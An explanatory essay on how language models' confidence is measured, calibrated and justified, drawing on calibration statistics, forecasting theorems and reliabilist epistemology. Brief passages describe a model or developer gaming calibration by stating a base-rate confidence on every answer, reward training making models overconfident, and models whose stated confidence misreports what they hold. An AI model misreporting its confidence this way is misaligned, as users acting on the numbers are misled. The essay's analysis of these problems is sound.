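# Justified and calibrated confidence in AI systems

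## What an AI system's confidence is, and the ways it can be good

Confidence is how likely a person or system considers a claim to be true. Philosophers also call it credence and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attach such a number to almost any answer, and their developers and users want to know when to trust it. Part of this problem is statistical, and we can study it by counting how often answers given at 90% confidence turn out to be right. Another part belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, including what separates a well-founded opinion from one that is right by luck.

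*What is justified credence?* (Pettigrew, 2018) begins with two people who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has looked at today's weather and remembers that around nine in ten days like it were followed by a sunny day. Halim is confident only because he really likes the sun. Pettigrew counts Aafira's confidence as justified and Halim's as unjustified, and most readers will agree, even though both are equally confident in the same claim.

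Justification is therefore different from accuracy, which for a single confidence is how close it is to the truth. One common measure of accuracy is the squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Aafira and Halim both score 0.01 if the sun shines and 0.81 if it rains, so they are equally accurate either way.

Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. Someone is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the claims they hold with 0.9 confidence are true. Aafira will be calibrated as long as the weather keeps to its pattern. Halim might be calibrated too, if he happens to live somewhere that is sunny nine days out of ten, but his wishing would not be the reason.

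Honest expression is a separate quality, which means reporting the confidence one actually holds. Halim is honest when he tells a friend "90%". If Aafira says "60%" so that nobody blames her for a spoiled picnic, she misreports a confidence that was justified.

### Four measurements under one name

To find out how sure Aafira is, we would ask her. With a language model, researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four different things they can measure. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates three of them with the question of who directed *Fight Club* (David Fincher).

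**Token probability** is the probability that a given token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. The model computes this for every token in its vocabulary as part of its basic operation. Researchers can give the model the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of "True". If it is 0.75, they take the model to be 75% confident. For an answer of several tokens, they often use the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities so that long answers do not score lower just because of their length.

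**Agreement among repeated samples** measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question. The answers can differ because the model normally picks its tokens at random, weighted by probability. If 95 of 100 runs produce "David Fincher", the confidence in that answer is about 95%. If 40 produce Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

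**A probe** is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. What a probe measures depends on what it was trained to predict. Many probes predict whether a statement is true. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses probes that predict whether the model's sampled answers will disagree with one another. This is different from predicting whether the answers are correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently.

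**Stated confidence** is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. It is the easiest of the four to obtain and often the only practical one, since most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out. That paper also sets out two accounts of where stated confidence comes from. It may simply report the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it may reflect a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes evidence for the richer account, in which internal signals explain variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. It also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that models encode calibration and stated confidence along orthogonal directions. If so, a model can contain usable information about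 its chance of being right that its stated confidence does not reflect.

### How far the choice of measurement changes the result

Researchers have often compared the calibration of stated confidence and token probability, and have reached opposite conclusions about which is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason why. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings. In each setting, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was correct the same, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. That text was either the question alone, which they called the "bare" version, or the full prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

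The average token score went from 0.149 to 0.732. These were the same answers from the same models.

Moving from the bare question to the full prompt also changes how token probability compares with stated confidence. Kim and Kang measured calibration by expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and the share of right answers. With the bare question, the size of the difference between the two kinds of confidence averaged 0.304 across settings. Changing the context shifted the difference by 0.287, almost as much. They also measured how well each score ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.702 throughout, while token probability went from clearly worse after the bare question, at 0.568, to somewhat better after the full prompt, at 0.757. On each measure, which kind of confidence did better changed in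 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes that the statistical intervals support. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction.

Stated confidence has its own problems. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. Replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with the standard one added 0.114. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The strongest correlation between any two formats was 0.247. In the third format, a right answer scored one point, a wrong one minus two and a pass zero, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases,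 but passed in over a quarter of those. Stated confidence also had almost no correlation (0.086) with what the probes read from the activations.

All of this comes from fairly small open models. Ghosh and colleagues used none above 7 billion parameters. Kim and Kang saw the same shift in models of up to 72 billion, but they tested no closed models and none that reason before answering. Some evidence suggests that the disorder shrinks as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) put 16 differently worded questions to models about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and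 Wilder used some of the responses to infer a single number per case, a degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other responses. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the remaining responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. One stated probability alone recovered over 90% of that predictive power in the best models, but it summarized the responses of weak models much less well.

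A strong model's stated confidence may therefore be a good guide to what the model will do. This experiment was not designed to test whether it is a good guide to what is true of the world, and Smolin and Wilder did not compare it with token probabilities or probes. For the weaker models at least, a claim that "the model's confidence" is well or badly calibrated means little unless one knows how that confidence was measured and with what prompt.

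### Whether a model has any confidence to measure

The measurements may disagree because language models have no credences to measure. Keeling and Street consider this possibility and argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They also argue that it is plausible, though unproven, that models have credences, and that even if they do, current methods of measuring them may not track them.

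Keeling and Street base their case for the literal reading on honesty. An engineer who wants only calibrated numbers could treat "the model is 80% confident" as shorthand for a useful number from the model. But many of the researchers involved say they want honest models, and Keeling and Street quote Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who warned that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual." That warning makes sense only if the model has a real confidence that the imitation would fail to report.

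Keeling and Street consider the argument that models have internal degrees of confidence because these may best explain how models can find their way around a simulated space from text commands and then describe it. Probes can also predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Neither finding settles whether models have degrees of confidence, because statistical patterns in language might account for the performance, and information about truth inside a network need not take the form of a belief, let alone a belief held to some degree.

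Their main doubt is about measurement, and it has a different source for each method. Stated confidence comes out of a lottery over tokens, so it is partly a matter of chance which number appears. Agreement among samples depends on settings that the user picks. One of these is the temperature T, which enters when the model turns its raw score x for each token into a probability:

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

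Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only options and the raw score for "Yes" is higher by 1. At temperature T = 1, "Yes" gets a probability of 73%. At T = 0.5 it gets 88%, and at T = 2 it gets 62%, though the model hasn't changed. Keeling and Street allow that the value used in training, typically 1, is a non-arbitrary choice, but they see no account of why the frequency of answers should reveal a credence even then. Another problem is that token probabilities attach to tokens, while a credence attaches to a claim. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, so one might add up their probabilities, but it is unclear how to count the 12% that goes to "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

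The point about chance seems the weakest of these. People also give slightly different numbers when asked twice, and Smolin and Wilder treat each output as a noisy signal of one underlying quantity, which works well for strong models. The gap between tokens and claims is more serious, and Kim and Kang's results are about what we would expect if the gap is real.

Researchers also set different standards for what counts as having a credence. Keeling and Street mean a psychologically real state that causes behaviour. Smolin and Wilder test only whether a model acts as if it had a credence, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that would require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before anyone attributes a belief. It also cites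 a finding by Freedman and Toni (2025) that the credences models report do not satisfy the basic axioms of probability.

Someone who doubts that language models have beliefs can still describe them as having "quasi-beliefs", a term from the philosopher David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. It applies to anything whose behaviour we can interpret as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach is too permissive, because ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. This objection is stronger against a loose use of the term than against a test like Smolin and Wilder's, which weak models do badly on.

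A reader who denies that models have beliefs can therefore still use most of these terms. Accuracy and calibration compare a number with the facts, so they apply even if the model has no mind. The reader can also ask whether the process that produces the number tracks the truth. For a counterpart to honest expression, the reader can compare the stated number with the one that best fits the model's decisions. If a model states 90% but makes choices that suit 50%, that is a mismatch on any view. Talk of a model's own reasons, and of its perspective on them, is harder to restate without assuming that the model has beliefs.

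### What makes a confidence justified, and for whom

Reliabilism is the view that a belief's justification depends on whether it "was reliably formed" (Beddor 2026, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*). What matters is how well the process behind the belief tracks the truth, whether or not the believer can tell. The view became prominent through Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". For a reliabilist, Halim's fault is that wishing is a poor way to find out about the weather. Applied to confidence, this means roughly that a process is reliable when the confidence it produces in claims matches how often those claims are true.

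Internalism is the view that justification depends on the evidence or reasons available from the believer's own perspective. On this view, Aafira does better than Halim because she remembers similar days and can see how that memory supports her forecast. A process that worked well would not justify her forecast if she had no idea why it worked.

On either view, having good reasons for one's confidence is different from being confident because of those reasons. Suppose Halim also remembers those similar days, but ignores the memory and stays 90% confident because he likes the sun. He has good reasons for his confidence, which philosophers call propositional justification. He lacks doxastic justification, which requires being confident because of those reasons, whereas Aafira has both kinds.

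Whether Aafira or Halim is justified is a different question from whether a friend planning a picnic should rely on what they say. The two are easy to confuse, especially with AI systems, where "can we trust its confidence?" could mean either. A stranger who knows nothing about how Aafira and Halim reached their forecasts gets the same information from her "90%" as from his, so her good reasons don't help the stranger. But a neighbour who has kept a tally and knows that it is sunny nine times in ten when Halim says "90%" has good reason to use his number, however he reached it.

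*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that deferring to a system is irrational if the system cannot demonstrate its superior reliability in the field at hand. This allows for a system that is reliable but that nobody yet has good reason to trust. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes how a system that is unreliable on its own can still contribute to a reliable team, provided the rules for working with it limit its influence on the final decision. A patient might then be justified in accepting the team's diagnosis even if the system's own output is unreliable.

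The two questions may also call for different standards. Hila (2025) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models reliably pass on information whose basis other people have already established, but have no reflective justification of their own. On Hila's account, users who accept the results without understanding them end up with less justified beliefs than they would otherwise have had. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) start from reliabilism in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, but still place an internalist demand on the user. They argue that when a computed result is meant to guide action, a responsible judgement that the system is reliable has to rest on justification internal to the person making it, and that this usually requires an institution in which different people check different parts.

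## Calibration: how it is defined and what it leaves out

Checking calibration requires more than one forecast. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) starts from a test by the statistician Philip Dawid, which takes all the days when the forecaster gave a chance of rain close to 25% and checks whether it rained on about a quarter of them.

Experts can be badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's results on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to good outcomes that happened only 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened about 12% of the time.

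### Measuring miscalibration

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists draw one. They sort a person's forecasts into ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), work out how often the event happened in each bin, and plot that frequency against the bin's midpoint. A calibrated person's points lie along the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.

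Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / N) × |r_j − b_j|

Here N is the total number of claims, n_j is the number in bin j, r_j is the share of claims in that bin that are true, and b_j is the average confidence across the bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 0.9 confident in 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.6 confident in the other 40, of which 24 are right. In the first bin, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, and in the second the two are equal, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

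The choice of bins can hide errors. If half the claims in a bin have 81% confidence and are true 89% of the time, while the other half have 89% confidence and are true 81% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

### The Brier score and its two parts

The Brier score is the average, over many claims, of the squared distance that gave Aafira and Halim 0.01 for a sunny day and 0.81 for a rainy one:

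BS = (1/N) × Σ_i (t_i − x_i)²

where x_i is the confidence in claim i, and t_i is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Dunn explains in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* why the squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the expected penalty for announcing a probability of x would be 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x. This is lowest at x = 1, so the forecaster would minimize it by exaggerating. With the squared distance, the expected penalty is lowest at x = 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest forecasts have the lowest expected penalty under it.

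The Brier score splits exactly into two parts. Put all claims with the same confidence b_j into group j, and let n_j and r_j again be the group's size and its share of true claims. Then BS = C + R, where

C = Σ_j (n_j / N) × (r_j − b_j)²  (the calibration score)

R = Σ_j (n_j / N) × r_j(1 − r_j)  (the refinement score)

This follows from the average penalty within each group. In group j, a share r_j of the claims are true and receive a penalty of (1 − b_j)² each, and the rest are false and receive b_j² each. The average penalty is r_j(1 − b_j)² + (1 − r_j)b_j², which equals (r_j − b_j)² + r_j(1 − r_j).

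C is similar to ECE but uses squared distances instead of absolute ones. R depends only on how the forecaster sorted the claims into groups, not on the confidence b_j. It is 0 if each group is all true or all false, and reaches its worst value, 0.25, if half the claims in every group are true.

Dunn's example of two ways to diagnose a broken finger shows the difference. A hospital sees 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a broken finger. The first method detects only swelling and gives every patient a 0.7 chance of a break. The second also accounts for pain. It gives a 0.5 chance to the 50 patients with little pain, 25 of whom have a break, and a 0.9 chance to the 50 with a lot of pain, 45 of whom do.

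| Method and group | Patients | Confidence | Broken | (r − b)² | r(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling only | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Swelling and pain: little pain | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swelling and pain: much pain | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 0 | 0.09 |

Both methods have a calibration score of 0, so their Brier scores equal their refinement scores, which are 0.21 for swelling alone and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.17 for swelling and pain. A doctor would prefer the second method, but no measure of calibration, including ECE, distinguishes it from the first.

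Refinement is harder than calibration to measure with one number. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, compare two forecasters over ten days, five of them wet. One gives a 20% chance of rain five times and 80% five times. The other gives 50% six times, 0% twice and 100% twice. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only in refinement. The second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better), but the first does slightly better under another proper rule, the spherical score. Calibration does not have this ambiguity. Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration error tends to zero under the Brier score, it also tends to zero under every other bounded proper rule.

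### Two cheap routes to calibration

The swelling-only method gets its perfect score by assigning every patient the base rate, the overall share of patients with a break. The same approach works for any subject, and Dunn discusses it as an objection that Alvin Goldman raised in 1986 and Teddy Seidenfeld in 1985. If 70% of the claims on which Lisa has an opinion are true, she can become perfectly calibrated by being 0.7 confident in every one of them. Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call her perfectly reliable for that. Dawid made a similar point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A weather forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, so calibration cannot be enough to make forecasts good.

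A chatbot developer could use the trick too. If a model gets 70% of a test right, adding "I'm 70% sure" to every answer brings its calibration error on that test to zero but doesn't help the user decide which answers to double-check. For some sets of claims, the trick works without knowing the base rate. If a set contains the negation of every claim in it, exactly half its claims are true, so a confidence of 0.5 in each claim is calibrated whatever the facts are. Dunn thinks Goldman's objection can be met, because a lucky match with the base rate would not last in similar cases.

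An outsider can also correct a forecaster's calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* mentions a common suggestion of treating a forecaster's "30%" as 20% if it rains on only 20% of the days when the forecaster says 30%. This brings C to zero and leaves R unchanged. The neighbour who tallies Halim's forecasts is doing this. A tally of the same numbers can't add refinement, because refinement depends on the forecaster having put different cases into different groups.

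Copying a base rate takes at least one fact about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without even that. In their setting, the forecaster announces a probability in each period and then learns whether the event happened. The result holds under these conditions:

- Each event either happens or does not (the proof extends easily to more than two outcomes).
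- The forecaster chooses from a finite list of numbers fixed in advance, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
- The forecaster picks the number by lottery, with odds that may depend on all earlier forecasts and outcomes.
- The outcome may depend on everything that happened in earlier periods, but not on the result of the current lottery.

Then for any ε above zero, there is a forecasting rule with a fine enough list that keeps the long-run calibration score below ε with a probability of more than 1 − ε, for every possible sequence of outcomes. The probability comes from the forecaster's own lottery, and the theorem assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) shows that N³ periods are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 periods are enough for an error of at most 0.1.

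The guarantee depends on the forecaster using a lottery. Suppose an opponent controls the rain and hears each forecast first. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that this opponent can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster draws at random between, say, 30% and 60%, and the opponent has to decide before seeing the draw. The guarantee therefore fails for forecasts that leak to people who can still change the outcome.

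Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker". If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, they could be calibrated easily by working out the chance of rain each day and announcing it, rounded to the nearest number on the list. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use, including random ones. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and it implies that the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that does well against all of them. Hart calls the first step clear and the second a big surprise.

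Calibration alone does not distinguish a meteorologist from someone who knows nothing about the weather. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their refinement scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

A forecaster can pass even stricter tests without knowing the true probabilities. One could require calibration separately on even-numbered days or on days after rain, but Foster and Vohra report in their survey that, for any countable list of such checks, some forecasting scheme satisfies them all on every sequence of outcomes. They also report a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, which covers any test that ends after a finite number of periods and that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would very probably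 pass. A forecaster who knows only how the test works can pass it with equally high probability.

These theorems show that calibration is limited evidence of knowledge, but they don't explain why language models are calibrated. The ignorant forecaster has to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and keeps adjusting to the record. A model that answers new questions without feedback can't do this. If its confidence is calibrated and also varies between questions, the explanation has to lie in what it learned beforehand.

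### Why language models can be calibrated at all

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is another proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the true frequencies. A base model, which has had only this training, often has well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter.

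It is less obvious why models should be calibrated on open questions, such as what the capital of France is, because training on single tokens never directly rewards giving the right total probability to all the wordings of "Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are still calibrated over meanings. They asked each question 50 times at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Calibration in this sense means, for example, that among questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers, that group's answer is right 70% of the time.

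Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily be improved. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60%, across all wordings of the answer at once, would cut the average loss by about 0.02 (from 0.696 to 0.673, counting only the choice between the top answer and everything else). Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They then assume that training finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.

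How easily a model can learn to adjust its confidence in an answer depends on whether it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each possible answer. Without that estimate, it can't raise or lower the probability of "Paris" from the start. A model can plausibly make this estimate when asked for a capital city, but not for a long calculation, where the answer depends on working it hasn't done yet. The argument that a model will be calibrated if this adjustment is easy to learn has been only partly proved, so much of the case rests on experiments.

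Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of questions: school maths, harder maths, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be difficult. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. When the base models reasoned step by step on maths problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it only slightly more often than the next most common one. In a further test on school maths, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's final answers directly from the question. The models whose answers could be predicted well this way were also better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

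The result covers only agreement among repeated samples, only the model's most frequent answer, and only questions similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds for stated confidence, and they would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The restriction to questions similar to the training text seems to me the most important limit, because training rewards agreement with text, and text is a guide to the truth only where its writers were mostly right.

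### What later training does to it

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations and people's judgements of its answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this tends to harm calibration even when it makes the model more accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the effect depended on the kind of training. The base version and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third, also trained on preferences between pairs of answers, was much worse. This fits their theory, because imitation uses the same proper penalty as the original training and preference learning does not.

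Training a model to maximize reward can make it overconfident. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, and the model earns a point for each right answer. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If it always gives the first, it averages 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the first answer every time. Once it does, its confidence, measured by agreement among samples, will be 100%, while its accuracy will be 60%.

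*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) documents this kind of effect in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. The models' confidence rose during training and their overconfidence got worse. Even before training, they had calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematical reasoning. Those initial errors are compatible with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who predict calibration only where a model can foresee its answer without working it out.

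Another side effect of chat training is that tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes. Many benchmarks also give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

Some of the damage can be repaired. *SupportCal* (2026) uses the base version of a model to guide adjustments to the temperature of the tuned version, which requires no questions with known answers. Stated confidence needs a different repair. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models state a few high values almost all the time. Rewarding calibration alone does not fix this, because reinforcement learning works on the numbers a model already produces, and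 it rarely produces low ones. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues therefore trained the models on examples spread across the whole range of confidence. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this reduced calibration error and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, at about the same accuracy.

### What a calibrated number is good for

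Poor calibration is worth fixing because people act on the probabilities a system reports. Suppose treating a broken finger does one unit of good and treating an unbroken one does four units of harm. A doctor should then treat whenever the chance of a break is above 80%. If an overconfident system gives each of the 100 patients in Dunn's example a 90% chance of a break, the doctor treats them all and expects a net benefit of 90 − 4 × 10 = 50 units. Only 70 of the patients have broken fingers, so the actual result is 70 − 4 × 30 = −50, a net loss of 50 units.

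With the calibrated 0.7 from the swelling-only method, the doctor treats nobody and loses nothing. No other response would have done better if applied to every patient given 0.7. With the method that also uses pain, the doctor treats the 50 patients at 0.9 and gets the expected benefit of 25 (45 − 4 × 5).

Foster and Hart (2026) prove that this holds in general. They define regret as what a decision-maker loses by taking each forecast at face value, compared with the best fixed response to each number. Every decision problem of this kind has its own proper scoring rule, and the calibration score under that rule equals the regret. If a forecaster's calibration error goes to zero and the stakes are bounded, average regret therefore goes to zero for every user at once. The doctor, the patient and the insurer can all use the same forecast even if they weigh outcomes differently.

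Calibration's guarantee applies to groups of patients, so although five of the 50 patients at 0.9 get a harmful treatment they didn't need, the doctor can't tell from the confidence score which five. The guarantee holds for future patients only if breaks are as common among them, at each level of confidence, as among the patients already counted.

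## The reliabilist account: confidence from a well-calibrated process

A calibrated record can come from skill, from copying a base rate, or from a randomized procedure that keeps adjusting to its own past results. To tell these apart, we have to ask how the confidence was produced, which is the central question in the reliabilist theory of justification.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arrived at reliabilism by asking why other theories fail. Being unable to doubt a belief does not make it justified, as one of these theories claims it does. During the Watergate scandal, some people may have been so dazzled by the presidency that they couldn't doubt Nixon's honesty even after the worst evidence came out, but they weren't justified in believing he was honest. A belief that is certain to be true can also be unjustified. Goldman imagines Humperdink, whose incompetent logic teacher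 has told him that any statement of the form "A or B or C..." with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink believes one such statement for this reason, without noticing that its seventh part is "I exist". Nobody could believe this statement and be wrong, but Humperdink isn't justified in believing it because he relied on a bad rule.

Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes or sustains a belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. A belief is therefore justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. By "process", Goldman means a general procedure that turns inputs, such as experiences, into beliefs. A procedure has a success rate because it can run many times. Even good reasoning often leads to false conclusions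 when the premises are false, so Goldman asks only that it lead to mostly true conclusions when the premises are true, and that the premises themselves be justified.

Justification comes in degrees on this theory. Someone who saw a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because distant glimpses lead to more mistakes. Believers can be justified without remembering their evidence. They also don't need to know that their processes are reliable, though some philosophers dispute this with the case of a clairvoyant who has no reason to believe they have the power.

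### From true beliefs to degrees of confidence

Goldman's theory judges a process by its ratio of true to false outputs, so it does not apply directly to confidence. If Aafira simply believes that tomorrow will be sunny, her belief will turn out to be true or false, but if she is 0.6 confident, nothing that happens tomorrow can make the 0.6 true or false.

Counting how often people's claims are true doesn't show whether their confidence in those claims is justified. In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang describes people who know that it rains on 90% of days in their city but are only 0.51 confident of rain on each day of the coming month. If it then rains every day, all the claims they favoured are true, but their confidence was still much too low.

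The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested a better approach in 1926, half a century before Goldman's paper. He imagined someone who habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever it is yellow. Ramsey said this person's confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome, so if 80% of them are, it should be 0.8. He also thought that the best confidence to place in a certain kind of memory feeling depends on how often the remembered event really happened. A single opinion is only true or false, he wrote, but we can "praise or blame opinions derivatively from our praise or blame of the habits" behind them.

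Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, reads this as an early version of today's reliabilist theories of confidence, with one gap. Suppose most yellow toadstools are unwholesome, but people only see the wholesome ones. Ramsey's proportion would then be high, even though the habit would almost always mislead. The relevant proportion is the share of unwholesome ones among the toadstools that people see and take to be yellow. Similarly, a chatbot's confidence should be judged by how often it is right on the questions people ask it, which may differ from those on a test.

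### Why calibration and not closeness to the truth

Ramsey's suggestion amounts to judging a process by its calibration. An alternative is to judge it by how close its confidence is to the truth, measured by the average Brier score. For all-or-nothing beliefs, the two standards largely agree. If we treat a belief as a confidence of 1, a process whose beliefs are true 95% of the time is both closer to the truth and better calibrated than one whose beliefs are true 70% of the time.

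The two standards can conflict when applied to degrees of confidence, and Dunn uses birdwatching to argue for calibration. One process detects a blue patch in a tree and produces 0.95 confidence that there is a blue jay. Few other things in trees are blue, so a jay is there 95% of the time. Another process detects a red patch and produces 0.7 confidence that there is a cardinal. Berries are red too, so a cardinal is there 70% of the time. A third process detects the same blue patches as the first but produces only 0.6 confidence that there is a blue jay.

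Dunn calculates the Brier scores, where lower is better. Splitting them into calibration and refinement shows where the penalties come from:

| Process | Confidence | Share true | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch, blue jay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Red patch, cardinal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Blue patch, timid | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.1225 | 0.0475 |

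The timid process has a better Brier score than the cardinal process. A reliabilist who measured reliability by Brier score would have to say that 0.6 confidence in a blue jay is better justified than 0.7 confidence in a cardinal. Dunn finds this absurd, because 0.7 is exactly the right response to a red patch, while 0.6 is a poor response to a blue one. The cardinal process loses points only for refinement, because it can't tell cardinals from berries.

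A reliabilist could accept the ranking. Reliabilists already allow that people in bad enough circumstances have few justified beliefs, and perhaps a birdwatcher among red berries is one of those people. Dunn replies that confidence comes in degrees, so a person with a weak clue can always lower their confidence to match it. It would be strange if no level of confidence were then justified. Other scores that reward closeness to the truth have the same problem as the Brier score, because the best possible score for a process that produces 0.7 is always worse than the best possible score for one that produces 0.95.

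Calibration doesn't measure how informative a confidence is, as Dunn illustrates with two burglar alarms. One responds to a certain sound with a confidence of 0.6 that there is a burglar, and is right 60% of the time. The other responds to a certain shadow with a confidence of 0.96, and is right 95% of the time. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but most people would rather have the second. Dunn answers that the second is more informative but not more reliable. This is a fair answer if the question is whether a confidence is justified, but it means that a system's confidence can always be fully justified and the system can still be of little help.

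### Cases that never happened

A process can also have a good record by luck. Dunn describes a crazy professor who, each day, lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question and tells the truth to the rest. Jane often asks him questions and by chance has always been even-numbered. Everything she has learned from him is true, but her way of forming beliefs isn't reliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier.

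Dunn therefore measures the reliability of a process in four steps:

1. Collect all the claims to which the process actually assigns a confidence, along with those to which it would assign one in nearby possible situations.
2. Group the claims by confidence.
3. For each group, take the squared difference between the confidence and the share of true claims.
4. Average these squared differences, weighting each group by its size.

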